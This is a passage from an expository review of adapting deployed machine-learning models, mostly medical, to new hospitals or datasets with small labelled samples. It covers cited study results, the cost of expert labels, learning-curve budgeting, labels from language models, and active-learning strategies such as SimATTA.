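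The fine-tuned models still did better on some measures. They agreed better with experts on the number of episodes at Twente and the Federal University, and gave fewer false alarms at Stanford and Twente. Stanford's result rests on seven patients, too few to be confident that 0.932 is better than 0.847. Since both kinds of training use the same labels, a project can try both for little more than the cost of computing.

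Training a new model on the target site's data can require far more than a small labelled sample. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* (2026) examines a model that finds cases of self-harm in emergency departments' triage notes. At a second hospital, its area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well it finds true cases without raising false alarms, was 0.78. Models trained solely on that hospital's notes reached 0.85, but they needed all six years of data to do so. The researchers estimate that gathering those data takes 6,320 person-hours.

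### A large study with ready-made labels

With enough local data, a project's choice of starting point hardly matters. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* (Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict whether nursing-home residents will need help with nine daily activities, such as bathing and walking. The original models came from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where 97% of the patients were men. The new population had 843,836 residents, 60% of them women.

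Some of the models use only diagnoses, age, sex and race. For predicting needs three months ahead, their average AUC fell from 0.761 to 0.595 in the new population, and adaptation raised it to 0.703, recovering 65% of the loss. Adaptation recovered 49% of the loss for current needs and 68% for needs a year ahead.

Models built entirely from the new data scored 0.700 at three months, almost the same as the adapted ones, so adaptation probably achieved about as much accuracy as these inputs allow. The remaining gap to 0.761 may mean that the new residents' needs are harder to predict, and in that case the 65% share understates how complete the adaptation was.

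The main adaptation used 80% of the residents, or about 675,000 people, which is far from a small sample. Ngana and colleagues also adapted the models on subsets ranging from 0.01% of the training data (about 68 people, if the percentages refer to patients) to 50%. AUC improved even with relatively small subsets, with diminishing returns as the subsets grew. The labels required no extra annotation because they came from assessments that nursing homes already carry out. A hospital that has to pay for labels can fit a curve of accuracy against sample size to its own first few results when it sets a budget.

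The study's most impressive scores came from a second group of models, which also use each resident's previous assessment. After adaptation, these had an AUC of about 0.96 at every time horizon, including a year ahead, where the original models had scored 0.772 in their own population. Ngana and colleagues suggest the scores are high because previous assessments are very informative, but the original models used them too. Models built from the new data also scored 0.96, so the improvement probably comes from something about the new dataset. Predictions normally get harder as the horizon lengthens, and the result shouldn't be counted as a success for adaptation until someone explains why these didn't.

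### Sixty images and a wide interval

Most hospitals are closer to the situation in Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *A deep learning model based on ultrasound imaging*. The model uses ultrasound images of fluid around the lungs to predict whether cancer is the cause. The team trained it on 601 patients at one Taiwanese hospital, fine-tuned it on 60 images from another, and tested it on 84 more, with one image per patient. The AUC was 0.814 at the first hospital and, after fine-tuning, 0.753 (95% interval 0.596 to 0.885) at the second.

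The interval excludes 0.5, so the adapted model very probably ranks malignant cases above benign ones more often than guessing would. But the true AUC could be about 0.6, which would be of little use in a clinic, or it could be higher than the score at the first hospital.

The result doesn't show that the 60 labels helped, because the study doesn't report how the original model performed on the second hospital's images. Testing the original and adapted models on the same 84 patients would have measured the difference more precisely than the wide interval suggests, since cases that are hard for one are often hard for the other.

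The uncertainty arises mainly because only 18 of the 84 test patients had benign disease. The model classified 11 of them correctly, a specificity of 61%, with an interval of 39% to 85%. Halving the width of these intervals would take roughly 340 patients at the same mix of cases. The mix also makes accuracy misleading, because the model was right 77.4% of the time, while calling every case malignant would have been right 78.6% of the time.

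The 0.753 may also be slightly too high. The team trained for one to ten passes through the adaptation set and checked performance on the test images throughout. If those checks influenced when training stopped, the test set was not fully independent.

### Earlier results

Studies from 2023 and 2024 had already found similar gains. In *Impact of localized fine tuning in the performance of segmentation and classification*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2023) adapted a model that separates malignant from benign lung nodules, using 440 labelled nodules from each of two hospitals. AUC rose from 0.812 to 0.851 at the first hospital and from 0.668 to 0.724 at the second, compared with 0.881 on source data. The gain was larger at the second hospital, but the evidence for it is weaker (p = 0.096, compared with 0.011 at the first).

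Kulkarni, Sherkhane and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the performance of a deep learning-based lung gross tumour volume segmentation*, adapted a Dutch model for outlining lung tumours to patients at a hospital in Mumbai. Fine-tuning on 94 patients raised the median Dice score from 0.63 to 0.77 in 103 other patients. The fine-tuned model still missed some tumours completely, with a Dice score of zero.

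Results can depend a good deal on which patients are in the adaptation set. In *Improving the Generalizability and Performance of an Ultrasound Deep Learning Model*, Wu, Smith and colleagues (2024) adapted a model that detects lung sliding, a movement whose absence can indicate a collapsed lung. They fine-tuned it on a third of 641 ultrasound clips from three outside hospitals, using five different random splits, and sensitivity ranged from 0.838 to 0.943. A final model, from a further split, raised accuracy from 0.782 to 0.830, mostly because it gave fewer false alarms.

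Chossegros, Delhommeau and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the generalizability of white blood cell classification with few-shot domain adaptation*, reported a much larger gain in average accuracy, from 0.59 to 0.89. They adapted a classifier of six blood cell types to eight image collections, using at most 100 labelled images from each. The gain includes the effect of a step that standardises the images' colours.

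### The cases side by side

| Task | Labelled data used | Measure | Source | Before | After | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing of gait, time frozen | 50 minutes per cohort | ICC | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.732 | 52% |
| Freezing of gait, episode count | the same 50 minutes | ICC | 0.573 | 0.298 | 0.623 | 118% |
| Daily activities, 3 months ahead, no previous assessment | about 675,000 patients | AUC | 0.761 | 0.595 | 0.703 | 65% |
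| Fluid around the lungs | 60 images | AUC | 0.814 | not reported | 0.753 | unknown |
| Lung nodules, first hospital | 440 nodules | AUC | 0.881 | 0.812 | 0.851 | 57% |
| Lung nodules, second hospital | 440 nodules | AUC | 0.881 | 0.668 | 0.724 | 26% |
| Lung tumour outlines | 94 patients | median Dice | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.77 | over 100% |
| Lung sliding | a third of 641 clips | accuracy | 0.889 | 0.782 | 0.830 | 45% |
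| Blood cells | up to 100 images per collection | accuracy | 0.88 and 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 77% to 103% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other, because labelling a minute of walking, a nodule and a patient takes different amounts of work, and a point of AUC isn't the same as a point of accuracy. Some source scores are also poor points of comparison. The Dutch tumour model's 0.68 comes from 20 patients, whose scans came from a different department from the training scans. The blood cell study has a range because its two source collections have quite different scores.

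Comparisons are somewhat safer between results that use the same measure. *ViT-radiomics fusion for lymph node classification in ultrasound images* (2026) reports that 64 images from a second centre, in 32 pairs of benign and malignant, raised AUC by 12 points, from 0.73 to 0.85. In contrast, 440 lung nodules brought gains of only 4 to 6 points.

### What makes recovery cheap or expensive

The size of the shift limits how much accuracy a labelled sample can recover. At Xuanwu, the freezing-of-gait model had lost so little accuracy that 50 minutes of labels improved its estimate of time frozen by only 0.021, although they removed most of the false alarms.

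The type of shift matters more. When the task stays the same and only the images look different, a few examples can be enough. *Data-centric strategies enable cross-center generalization of convolutional neural networks* (2026) concerns models that separate the brain from the rest of a CT scan. Models fine-tuned on five annotated scans did better than the original model, and 15 scans worked better than five, but 75 were not significantly better than 15. A few scans may be enough here because brains look much alike across hospitals and each annotated scan supplies a label for every pixel.

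A new labelling rule can be harder to learn, as at Stanford, because the model must unlearn some of its earlier training. Recovering accuracy is harder still when the new patients have a milder form of the disease that even experts struggle to identify, as in Mobilise-D.

With more classes, each gets a smaller share of the labels, and a rare class may get almost none. Chossegros and colleagues chose their 100 images in proportion to how common each cell type was. In one Munich collection, basophils make up 0.43% of the cells, so a proportional sample of 100 contains one at most. After fine-tuning, the model identified only 13% of that collection's basophils. In another collection, where basophils make up about 2% of the cells, it identified 36%. Larger samples had little effect on overall accuracy but improved results for rare classes in one collection.

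A random sample needs about m/π labels to include m examples of a class with frequency π. Collecting 20 basophils from the Munich cells this way would take around 4,700 labels. The lymph node study avoided this problem by using equal numbers of benign and malignant images, and sensitivity to malignant nodes rose from 31% to 70%. Performance on a rare class can also fall while the average improves, as happened with the most dangerous bowel lesions in Nomiya and colleagues' study.

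Even a large set of labels may contain too few of the cases that matter. Wu, Smith and colleagues, for example, had only 84 clips without lung sliding. Sensitivity changed little when they trained on a sixth or a third of the data, but dropped when they trained on half.

Finally, a good starting model reduces the number of labels a site needs. Without any training on the source collections, Chossegros and colleagues' blood cell classifier averaged 0.48 instead of 0.89. *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (McConnell, Vasudev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model first trained on more than 98,000 chest scans without disease labels, by reconstructing each scan with three-quarters of it hidden. When fine-tuned to detect particular diseases, it matched or beat other models with only a fraction of the labelled data. A hospital with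 a small annotation budget may therefore gain more from switching to a better starting model than from buying another hundred labels.

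## What expert labels cost and how to set the budget

The price of a label depends on how long an expert spends on each case, what an hour of that expert's time costs, how many experts read each case, and how often they disagree. Suppose each reading takes t minutes at w dollars an hour, r people read every case, and a share d of the cases goes to one further reader. Then

$$\text{price per label}=\frac{t}{60}\cdot w\cdot(r+d)$$

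At $200 an hour, a 3-minute judgement costs $10. If two experts read every case and a third settles the 15% on which they disagree, a label costs an average of $10 × 2.15, or $21.50, and 300 labels cost $6,450.

The hourly rate is realistic for a US radiologist. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives a median hourly wage of $202.34 for radiologists in May 2025, and $150.19 for pathologists. The share of disputes is plausible too. In *MammoExpert* (2026), a dataset of mammograms labelled by senior radiologists, a panel settled disagreements on 6.8% of cases. *ACORD* (Wang, Zubkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a 21% disagreement rate when people rated contract clauses.

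Many medical cases take longer than three minutes to label. *FLARE* (2026), a framework for costing medical AI, estimates that a radiologist needs 22 minutes per case (range 17 to 27). At $200 an hour, one reading costs $73. A label with two readers and the same share of disputes costs $158, so 300 labels cost $47,300.

### Rates in medicine and law

A project also has to choose the right hourly rate. *FLARE* prices a radiologist at 44.61 Canadian dollars an hour, slightly less than a data scientist. That is far too low for a US hospital, yet even at that rate, labelling accounts for 65% of the cost of preparing a case and training on it. The Bureau's wages leave out benefits, and a hospital that takes a radiologist off clinical work also has to get that work done some other way.

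In law, the gap between wages and fees is even larger. US lawyers earn $89.35 an hour on average, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but Wang and colleagues used market rates of $550 an hour for attorneys and $150 for everyone else to estimate that their dataset would cost over $1 million. That is over $300 for each of the roughly 3,000 clauses that people rated individually, including the time spent finding the clauses. The average across all 126,000 query-clause pairs in the dataset is only about $8, because the remaining clauses were of an unrelated type and automatically received the lowest rating.

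Many research projects pay much less. For *LexPilot* (2026), two law graduates in China judged whether people's legal questions contained enough information. Korean legal experts revised and evaluated questions and answers for *KoBLEX* (2025). Students broke court cases down into facts and evidence for *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures* (2025). For *MRMR* (2025), annotators labelled questions in their own academic subjects.

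| Work | Minutes per item | Pay per hour | Cost of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology case (*FLARE*'s time, US median wage) | 22 | about $200 | $73 |
| Court case (*A Law Reasoning Benchmark*) | 55 | $7.50 | $6.88 |
| Academic question (*MRMR*) | 10 | $7 | $1.17 |
| Legal question and answer (*KoBLEX*) | 1.9 | about $30 | $0.94 |
| Legal consultation (*LexPilot*) | 1.1 | $15 | $0.28 |

Training the annotators adds a fixed cost, which matters most for small samples. If two radiologists each spend five hours agreeing on guidelines, the training costs $2,000, or $20 per label for 100 labels. Some projects pay by the item instead of the hour. *CaseGen* (2025) paid legal experts $10.95 for each example that passed review, after a trial of five examples.

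### When experts disagree

Having two experts label every case, with a third settling disagreements, more than doubles the cost of a label. Suppose the question is yes or no and each expert is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The first two will disagree on 18% of cases, so each label takes 2.18 readings on average, and the final label is wrong 2.8% of the time instead of 10%. Real experts tend to make mistakes on the same ambiguous cases, so the improvement is usually smaller.

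Wrong labels limit what a test can show. If a share e of the test labels is wrong, and those errors are unrelated to the model's, a model with true accuracy A will have a measured accuracy of

$$A(1-e)+(1-A)e$$

If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%, and a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 86%. Measured differences between models equal the true differences multiplied by 1 − 2e, where e is the share of wrong labels, so a true gain of 5 points appears as 4.

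Random errors do less damage in the adaptation set, where they partly cancel out. A label's value for training is roughly proportional to the square of the same factor. A label from one reader is then worth 0.64 of a perfect label, while one from two readers and a tie-breaker is worth 0.89 but costs 2.18 times as much. When unlabelled cases are plentiful, it is usually better to buy single readings for training and save the extra readers for the held-out target set.

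That only works if the readers apply the same rules, because a model can learn one reader's consistent mistake. In *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up* (2025), two medical residents first labelled the same radiology reports, with weekly feedback from a radiologist. Once their agreement reached an F1 score of 0.896 (1 is perfect), they worked on separate reports. Both residents read 160 of the 400 reports and only one read each of the others, so the labelling took 560 readings instead of 800.

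Even specialists disagree on some labels. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, had three chest radiologists review each of 1,000 X-rays. Agreement with the majority, measured by kappa, was above 0.7 for nine of twelve findings but only 0.484 for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung. These figures overstate agreement because each radiologist's own vote counts towards the majority. If a team bought more labels for airspace opacity, its model would partly learn the habits of individual radiologists.

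*AcuityBench* (2026) keeps some of this disagreement in its labels. Five emergency physicians rate how urgently each patient needs care, and the final label can fall between two levels. Collecting these ratings is expensive, but they identify cases where a test should perhaps accept either level.

### How much the next labels will help

Error usually falls quickly with the first labels and more slowly after that. A common way to describe this learning curve is

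$$\text{error}(n)=c+a\,n^{-b}$$

where n is the number of labels in the adaptation set. The floor c is the error that remains however many labels of the same kind a project buys, a sets how much error labels can remove, and b sets how fast it falls.

With c = 8, a = 40 and b = 0.5, the error is 12% at 100 labels, 10% at 400 and 9% at 1,600. At $21.50 a label, going from 100 to 400 labels costs $6,450 and cuts the error by two percentage points, while going from 400 to 1,600 costs $25,800 and cuts it by one. At the radiology price of $158 a label, those last 1,200 labels cost about $189,000.

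A project can estimate its own curve from a pilot:

1. Label 200 random target cases, in addition to the held-out target set.
2. Fine-tune the deployed model on subsets of 25, 50, 100 and 200 cases, starting from the deployed weights each time. Repeat the smaller sizes with different random subsets.
3. Measure every version on the same held-out cases and average the errors for each size.
4. Try values of b from 0.1 to 1. For each one, fit a straight line to the errors plotted against n^(-b). The line's intercept is c and its slope is a. Keep the b that fits best.
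5. Repeat the fit with the held-out cases randomly resampled, to see how much the forecast changes.

The forecast will often change a lot. For example, a second curve, 29.3·n^(-0.188), has no floor but stays within 0.4 points of the first between 25 and 200 labels. A held-out set of 400 cases measures an error of 12% to within about 3 points, so a pilot is unlikely to show which curve is right. Yet the second curve predicts that spending $25,800 to go from 400 to 1,600 labels would gain 2.2 points instead of 1.0.

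Forecasts can also fail on real data. In *Self-Train, Then Buy*, Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026) adapted hate-speech classifiers to new datasets. Using human labels alone, the average AUC was 0.765 with 200 labels, 0.852 with 1,000 and 0.891 with 2,000. Measured as 1 minus AUC, error fell from 23.5 points to 14.8 and then 10.9. A curve fitted to the first two results with an error floor of zero predicts 12.1 points at 2,000 labels, and any higher floor makes the prediction worse. The second thousand labels reduced error by 3.9 points, compared with a predicted reduction of at most 2.7.

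### When to stop buying

One more label reduces the error by roughly a·b·n^(-b-1). If removing one point of error is worth V dollars and a label costs P, it pays to keep buying until

$$n^*=\left(\frac{a\,b\,V}{P}\right)^{1/(1+b)}$$

Suppose a clinic uses the model on 10,000 cases a year and each mistake costs $100 to correct. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point would prevent 100 mistakes and save $10,000 over a year. Using the first curve above, the clinic should stop at about 440 labels if each costs $21.50, and at about 120 if each costs $158.

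With the second curve, the stopping point at the cheaper price is about 740 labels. When plausible curves give different stopping points, the clinic can buy labels up to the lower number, fit the curve again and then decide whether to buy more. It can stop earlier if the model already meets the required accuracy with a safe margin. It should also stop if every plausible error floor is above the error it can accept, since more labels of the same kind won't reduce the error enough.

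The calculation should use the errors that matter most. If a missed melanoma does far more harm than a false alarm, a curve for overall error will give the wrong budget.

### Dividing labels between adaptation and testing

Suppose a project can afford 600 labels in total and the first learning curve applies:

| Adaptation labels | Test labels | Expected accuracy | 95% margin | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
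| 400 | 200 | 90.0% | ±4.2 points | 85.8% |
| 300 | 300 | 89.7% | ±3.4 points | 86.2% |
| 200 | 400 | 89.2% | ±3.0 points | 86.1% |

If the project has to show an accuracy of at least 86%, the first split produces the best model, but the project would typically fail to prove that the model meets this threshold. An even split is a reasonable starting point here. The 100 to 400 random cases used to measure the original loss can serve as the test set, so the project may already have paid for its test labels. A project that has to prove sensitivity to a rare disease will need to spend much more of its budget on testing.

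### Asking cheaper experts first

Less expensive experts can answer some questions. Wu, Moraffah and colleagues (2025) built a system that decides which questions to ask and which expert should answer each one (*Active Domain Knowledge Acquisition with 100-Dollar Budget*). They collected 48,219 questions that the language model Llama2-7B had failed to answer, all from biomedical papers published in 2024. Experts charged $0.10 to $0.50 per answer, so $100 bought 200 to 1,000 answers for fine-tuning.

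Another language model judged 16.7% of the adapted model's answers to be essentially correct, compared with 11.7% for the best competing method and 6.7% for random choices. In a trial with one doctor and four PhD students, the system scored 15.2%, compared with 12.5% for the best alternative tested and 7.5% for random choices. Spending more than $100 brought little further improvement.

The $100 budget was simulated, though. The experts answered during their normal working hours for no extra pay, and the prices reflect only typical differences in salary. At the median wage for US family doctors, $117.39 an hour, $0.50 pays for about 15 seconds. If each answer takes three minutes, 200 answers would cost about $1,170. The study is good evidence for matching questions to experts, but not for how much expert knowledge $100 can buy.

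### Having experts correct a model's labels

Checking a suggested label may be faster for an expert than labelling from scratch. In *MRMR*, labelling a question took 10 minutes and checking it took 4. In *A Law Reasoning Benchmark*, the times were 55 and 20 minutes. The checkers in both papers were reviewing other people's labels, so these figures are only a rough guide to the possible saving. If checking takes 40% of the original time and the expert redoes a share s of the labels from scratch, the total is 0.4 + s of the original time. Suggestions therefore save time only if the expert redoes fewer than 60% of the labels.

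Wei and colleagues used two language models to turn written X-ray reports into suggested labels, which radiologists compared with the images. In 61.9% of cases, most of the reviewers didn't fully accept the suggestions. If each of those cases had needed a new label, checking the suggestions would have saved nothing on them. In practice, suggestions would probably save more than that, because the 61.9% includes some that reviewers mostly agreed with, and the team deliberately chose many X-rays with several findings. Before committing to this approach, a project could time its experts on 20 cases with suggestions and 20 without.

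A cheap model can also create extra reading for the expert. *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025) tested how well models pick out the sentences that contain a court's reasoning. DeepSeek found about as much of the reasoning as Sol, a more expensive model, but selected over twice as many sentences. Running the whole benchmark cost $9 with DeepSeek and $103 with Sol. If a lawyer charges $550 an hour, about ten minutes of extra reading would cancel the $94 saving.

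Experts may also accept a plausible suggestion that they would never have made. To check for this, a project can hide the suggestions for a random tenth of the cases and compare those labels with the rest. Experts who label the held-out target set shouldn't see the deployed model's answers, because any tendency to agree with them would inflate the model's score.

### Labels from a language model

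Labels made entirely by a language model are much cheaper. In *MythTriage* (2025), clinical experts took about 3 minutes to check a video for eight myths about opioid addiction. At that speed, a person would need about 8,200 hours to label 164,000 videos, which would cost $59,500 at the US minimum wage or about $960,000 at a family doctor's wage. *MythTriage* estimates that GPT-4o could label them for $21,790.

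Shubeli and colleagues tested how far such labels can replace human ones. They trained a small classifier (BERT) on each of three hate-speech datasets and adapted it to each of the other two. A larger model, LLaMA-3, labelled posts from the new dataset, and the researchers kept the labels it was at least 85% confident in. They then added human labels, which replaced LLaMA-3's wherever a post had both. The table shows the average AUC over the six adaptations when posts for human labelling were chosen at random.

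| Human labels | Human labels only | Human and LLaMA labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.672 | 0.861 |
| 200 | 0.765 | 0.865 |
| 1,000 | 0.852 | 0.882 |
| 2,000 | 0.891 | 0.899 |

Training BERT on LLaMA's labels alone worked as well as training it on more than 1,000 human labels. Adding the first 200 human labels after that barely improved BERT, so a project that has already trained on a language model's labels should probably use its first human labels for testing.

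The best option without human labels, either LLaMA itself or BERT trained on LLaMA's labels, had an average AUC of 0.881. Combining LLaMA's labels with human ones beat that option after 200 to 800 human labels, depending on the datasets. This range is slightly optimistic because the researchers picked the best combination using the test results.

These public datasets may also have been in LLaMA's training data. The researchers therefore ran another test on a fourth dataset, after removing posts that appeared in the public training data of a similar model, OLMo-7B. OLMo-7B's labels still helped, but BERT didn't outperform OLMo-7B even with 2,000 human labels.

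### When cheap labels repeat the model's mistakes

The deployed model is the riskiest source of cheap labels, because pseudo-labelling can compound its errors. When Shubeli and colleagues trained BERT on its own confident predictions, its average AUC fell from 0.672 to 0.647.

A separate language model can also mislabel data. Among LLaMA's confident labels, 7.3% were wrong on one dataset, 24.2% on another and 35.2% on the third. On the third, 99% of the errors were harmless posts labelled as hate speech, which suggests that LLaMA was using a broader definition than the human annotators. Adding more labels won't cancel out errors like these, because they consistently favour one class. Before training on a model's labels, a project should compare them with human labels for each class.

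A weak labelling model is of little use. OLMo-1B, a much smaller model, got 41% of its confident labels wrong. Adding its labels to 200 human labels raised BERT's AUC by 0.032, but adding them to 2,000 human labels lowered it by 0.003.

Human labels can also mislead a model if they come from data unlike the target. In HatEval, one of the datasets, certain hashtags and terms appear in hate speech at different rates in the official test set than in the training data. BERT, trained on LLaMA's labels and 2,000 human labels from the training data, reached an AUC of only 0.657 or 0.683 on that test set, depending on which dataset it started from. LLaMA scored 0.763 without any adaptation.

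### Sending only the hard cases to people

A project can also let models label the easy cases and pay people for the rest. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an uncertainty score to divide cases among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a human expert. The fast model labels cases below a lower threshold, the reasoning model labels those between the lower and upper thresholds, and the expert labels everything else.

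To set the thresholds, people label a random calibration sample. For each possible pair of thresholds, the method estimates the share of wrong labels R̂ and requires that

$$\hat R+1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\le\varepsilon$$

where m is the size of the sample, s is the standard deviation of the error on a single case, and ε is the highest acceptable error rate. It then picks the cheapest pair that passes. With 300 calibration cases, an estimated error of 3% gives an upper limit of about 4.6%, which would pass a 5% target. For large samples, this keeps the true error below the target about 95% of the time.

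With a 5% error target, the method cut costs by 78.5% on a set of maths problems and 49.4% on general knowledge questions, with average errors of 4.0% and 4.1%. These savings exclude the cost of the calibration labels. For the maths problems, people labelled about 270 of 300 calibration cases so that the system could label 200 others. Counting those labels reduces the saving to about 36% at most. The method makes more sense when thousands of cases need labels, because the calibration cost stays the same.

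This study also uses a stand-in for a real expert's wage, the cost of generating 32,768 tokens (pieces of text) with a model, which is about 0.2 Chinese yuan at one of the prices the researchers used. At real wages, the models' running costs would hardly matter, and the percentage saved would be close to the share of cases that no expert has to read.

Savings shrink when the models perform poorly. Zeng and colleagues calibrated an image-labelling version of the method on ordinary photographs and applied it to photographs with altered brightness. As the alteration increased, the saving fell from 41% to 21%, while the error stayed between 4.1% and 4.5%. On a set of logic puzzles, using two weak models cost 20% more than using experts for everything.

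The brightness test is encouraging, but the models' confidence in that test fell as the images got harder, so more cases went to the expert. Under concept shift, a model can be wrong with the same confidence as before, and its mistakes would then enter the adaptation set without a person seeing them. The calibration sample therefore has to come from the target distribution. Even then, the 5% target is an average over all cases, so most of the errors could fall on one rare class.

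## Choosing which examples to label, and when

A hospital that can pay for 300 labels may have 30,000 unlabelled images to choose from. The simplest approach is to choose the 300 at random. A random sample contains each kind of case in roughly the proportions that occur in deployment, and the hospital can send the whole batch to the experts at once. Because the images are chosen at random, the hospital can also decide later which go into the adaptation set and which into the held-out target set.

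Many labels on randomly chosen examples do little to improve the model. If the model is already right 80% of the time, about 80 of every 100 labels only confirm its predictions. Rare classes may also hardly appear in the sample.

### Uncertainty, coverage and class

*Uncertainty sampling* means labelling the examples on which the model's predictions are least certain. These may be the examples with the highest prediction entropy, the lowest top probability ("least confidence") or the smallest gap between the two most likely classes ("margin"). An image with class probabilities of 48%, 47% and 5% has a margin of one percentage point.

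*Coverage sampling* spreads the labels over different kinds of input. One version groups images with similar internal features into clusters and labels the image nearest the centre of each. Another, K-centre, repeatedly picks the image farthest from all those already picked.

Li, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation*, combine uncertainty with coverage. They multiply each image's feature vector f by the model's doubt about it, then apply K-centre to the result:

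$$g=(1-p_1+p_2)\,f$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities. With probabilities of 95% and 3%, the vector shrinks to 8% of its length, so images with confident predictions end up close together and a few labels cover them all. With 48% and 47%, the vector keeps 99% of its length. Images with uncertain predictions therefore stay far apart, and K-centre picks more of them.

*Class sampling* sets a quota for each class, or for each subgroup such as a scanner or a ward. The true classes are unknown before labelling, so class quotas have to use the model's predictions. In Chossegros and colleagues' Munich blood cell data, finding 20 basophils by random sampling would take around 4,700 labels. If one in five predicted basophils is correct, labelling 100 of them would be enough. However, this finds only basophils that the model already classifies correctly, so a project still needs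 to label some randomly chosen cells to find the ones it misses.

*4D Point Cloud Segmentation via Active Test-Time Adaptation* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to a rare class without a quota. The model sorts the points in a self-driving car's laser scans into classes such as road, vehicle and pedestrian. The researchers took a model trained on simulated scans and adapted it to real ones by labelling 1% of the points. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, as a percentage of their combined area.

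Random labels raised the average score by 12.6 points, but the score for pedestrians fell by 11.6 points from a starting value of only 14.2. Choosing points by entropy or margin gave almost the same results. Gong and colleagues' own method divides a budget of B labels so that class k receives

$$B_k=B\cdot\frac{1/n_k}{\sum_j 1/n_j}$$

where n_k is the number of points the model assigns to that class. A class with 1,000 predicted points gets ten times as many labels as one with 10,000. With this quota and several other changes, the average rose by 18.9 points and the pedestrian score by 13.3. The quota isn't a complete solution, since pedestrians lost 1.8 points on another pair of datasets.

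### When labels are very few

Uncertainty sampling often does no better than random sampling when labels are scarce. *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024) compares popular selection methods on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Below 500 labels, almost none beat random sampling, and below about 100, none did so reliably. *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning* (2019) found no method that consistently beat random sampling with up to 2,000 labels. With 250 labels added per round, the best results came from labelling randomly chosen images and also training on the unlabelled ones.

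*Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) tests a method that divides the images into clusters and picks a typical image from each to label. With one to ten labels per class, it beat random sampling by a large margin. The other methods in the comparison did about as well as random sampling or worse.

*Uncertainty Herding* (2024) suggests that uncertainty sampling fails when there are few labels because the model's uncertainty estimates are still unreliable. Coverage methods work better at that stage, but uncertainty sampling overtakes them once labels are plentiful. Uncertainty sampling can also use up a small labelling budget on near-copies, such as 20 blurred photographs of the same mole, or on images so ambiguous that experts disagree about them.

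These studies mostly concern models that are still learning their task. A deployed model can already do its task, so its uncertainty may be more informative. Gui, Li and Ji (2024), in *Active Test-Time Adaptation*, give mixed evidence. They used 300 labels to adapt a model trained on the photographs in PACS to the collection's art, cartoons and sketches. On art, choosing examples by entropy gave 88.0% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for random choice. On sketches, entropy gave 80.6%, compared with 84.3% for random choice.

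Uncertainty sampling doesn't select a model's confident mistakes, which makes it a poor choice under concept shift. With fewer than about ten labels per class, I expect random or typical cases to be safer, with a minimum quota for each important class. A project can add uncertain cases after the first round of fine-tuning.

### Why chosen labels can't measure accuracy

Accuracy measured only on examples chosen for their difficulty understates a model's overall accuracy. Shi, Lyu and Peng (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Active Test-Time Adaptation with Conformal Prediction*, tested a selection method on PACS. The model correctly classified 75% of all the images as they arrived, but only 34% of those selected for labelling.

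Weighting can correct the estimate if the selection involves chance and the probabilities are known. Suppose each case i in a pool of N has a known probability q_i of selection. Then an unbiased estimate of accuracy is

$$\hat A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{labelled}}\frac{c_i}{q_i}$$

where c_i is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. For example, a skin classifier predicts melanoma for 10% of images, and a clinic labels 100 random images from that group and 100 from the rest. The model is right on 60 of the first hundred and 90 of the second. The plain average is 75%, but the correct estimate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90%, or 87%.

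Weighting cannot make a sample representative if the method always selects the most uncertain cases, because the other cases have no chance of being selected. The held-out target set therefore needs to be drawn separately, either at random or with known selection probabilities.

Using a few chosen labels to tune the adaptation can also increase error. Li and colleagues tried seven learning rates for Tent, the entropy-minimisation method, on ImageNet-C, and the error averaged 73.1%. When they used about two chosen labels per batch to pick the learning rate during adaptation, the error rose to 90.5%. Biased selection may not be the only cause, because so few labels also make it easy to overfit to the latest images. Penalising departures from the original model's predictions and averaging the scores over time reduced the error to 62.6%.

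### SimATTA: asking about new kinds of input

In active test-time adaptation, the system sees one small batch at a time and has to decide what to ask before most of the data has arrived. Gui and colleagues' method, SimATTA, handles each batch as follows:

1. The current model predicts every image. These are the predictions that users receive.
2. A frozen copy of the original model also predicts the batch. Where its entropy is below a low threshold, SimATTA stores the image with that prediction as its label.
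3. Images on which the current model's entropy is above a high threshold become candidates for human labelling.
4. SimATTA clusters the candidates together with the images that people have already labelled. Each labelled image carries the weight of all the earlier images it represents.
5. If a cluster already contains a labelled image, it needs no new label. In every other cluster, a person labels the image nearest the centre.
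6. The model trains on the human labels and the stored predictions together. The number of clusters then grows, to make room for new kinds of input.

The confident images are meant to prevent forgetting, since they tend to resemble the source data. In one check, Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 300 low-entropy (confident) images, and its loss was 0.06 on source data but 1.88 on target data. With 300 high-entropy (uncertain) images instead, the loss was 0.85 on source data and 0.77 on target data. Training on both kinds is meant to improve target predictions without making source predictions worse.

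The table shows accuracy on PACS for a model trained on photographs. SimATTA used fewer than 300 labels. The figures are from the end of the stream unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Method | Photographs | Art | Cartoons | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 99.7% | 59.4% | 28.0% | 42.9% |
| Recomputed batch-normalisation statistics | 98.7% | 68.1% | 64.9% | 54.6% |
| Tent, 1 step per batch | 97.6% | 66.9% | 64.1% | 42.6% |
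| Tent, 10 steps per batch | 62.6% | 34.5% | 40.6% | 13.6% |
| SimATTA, during the stream | – | 76.9% | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| SimATTA, after the stream | 98.8% | 84.5% | 82.3% | 81.5% |

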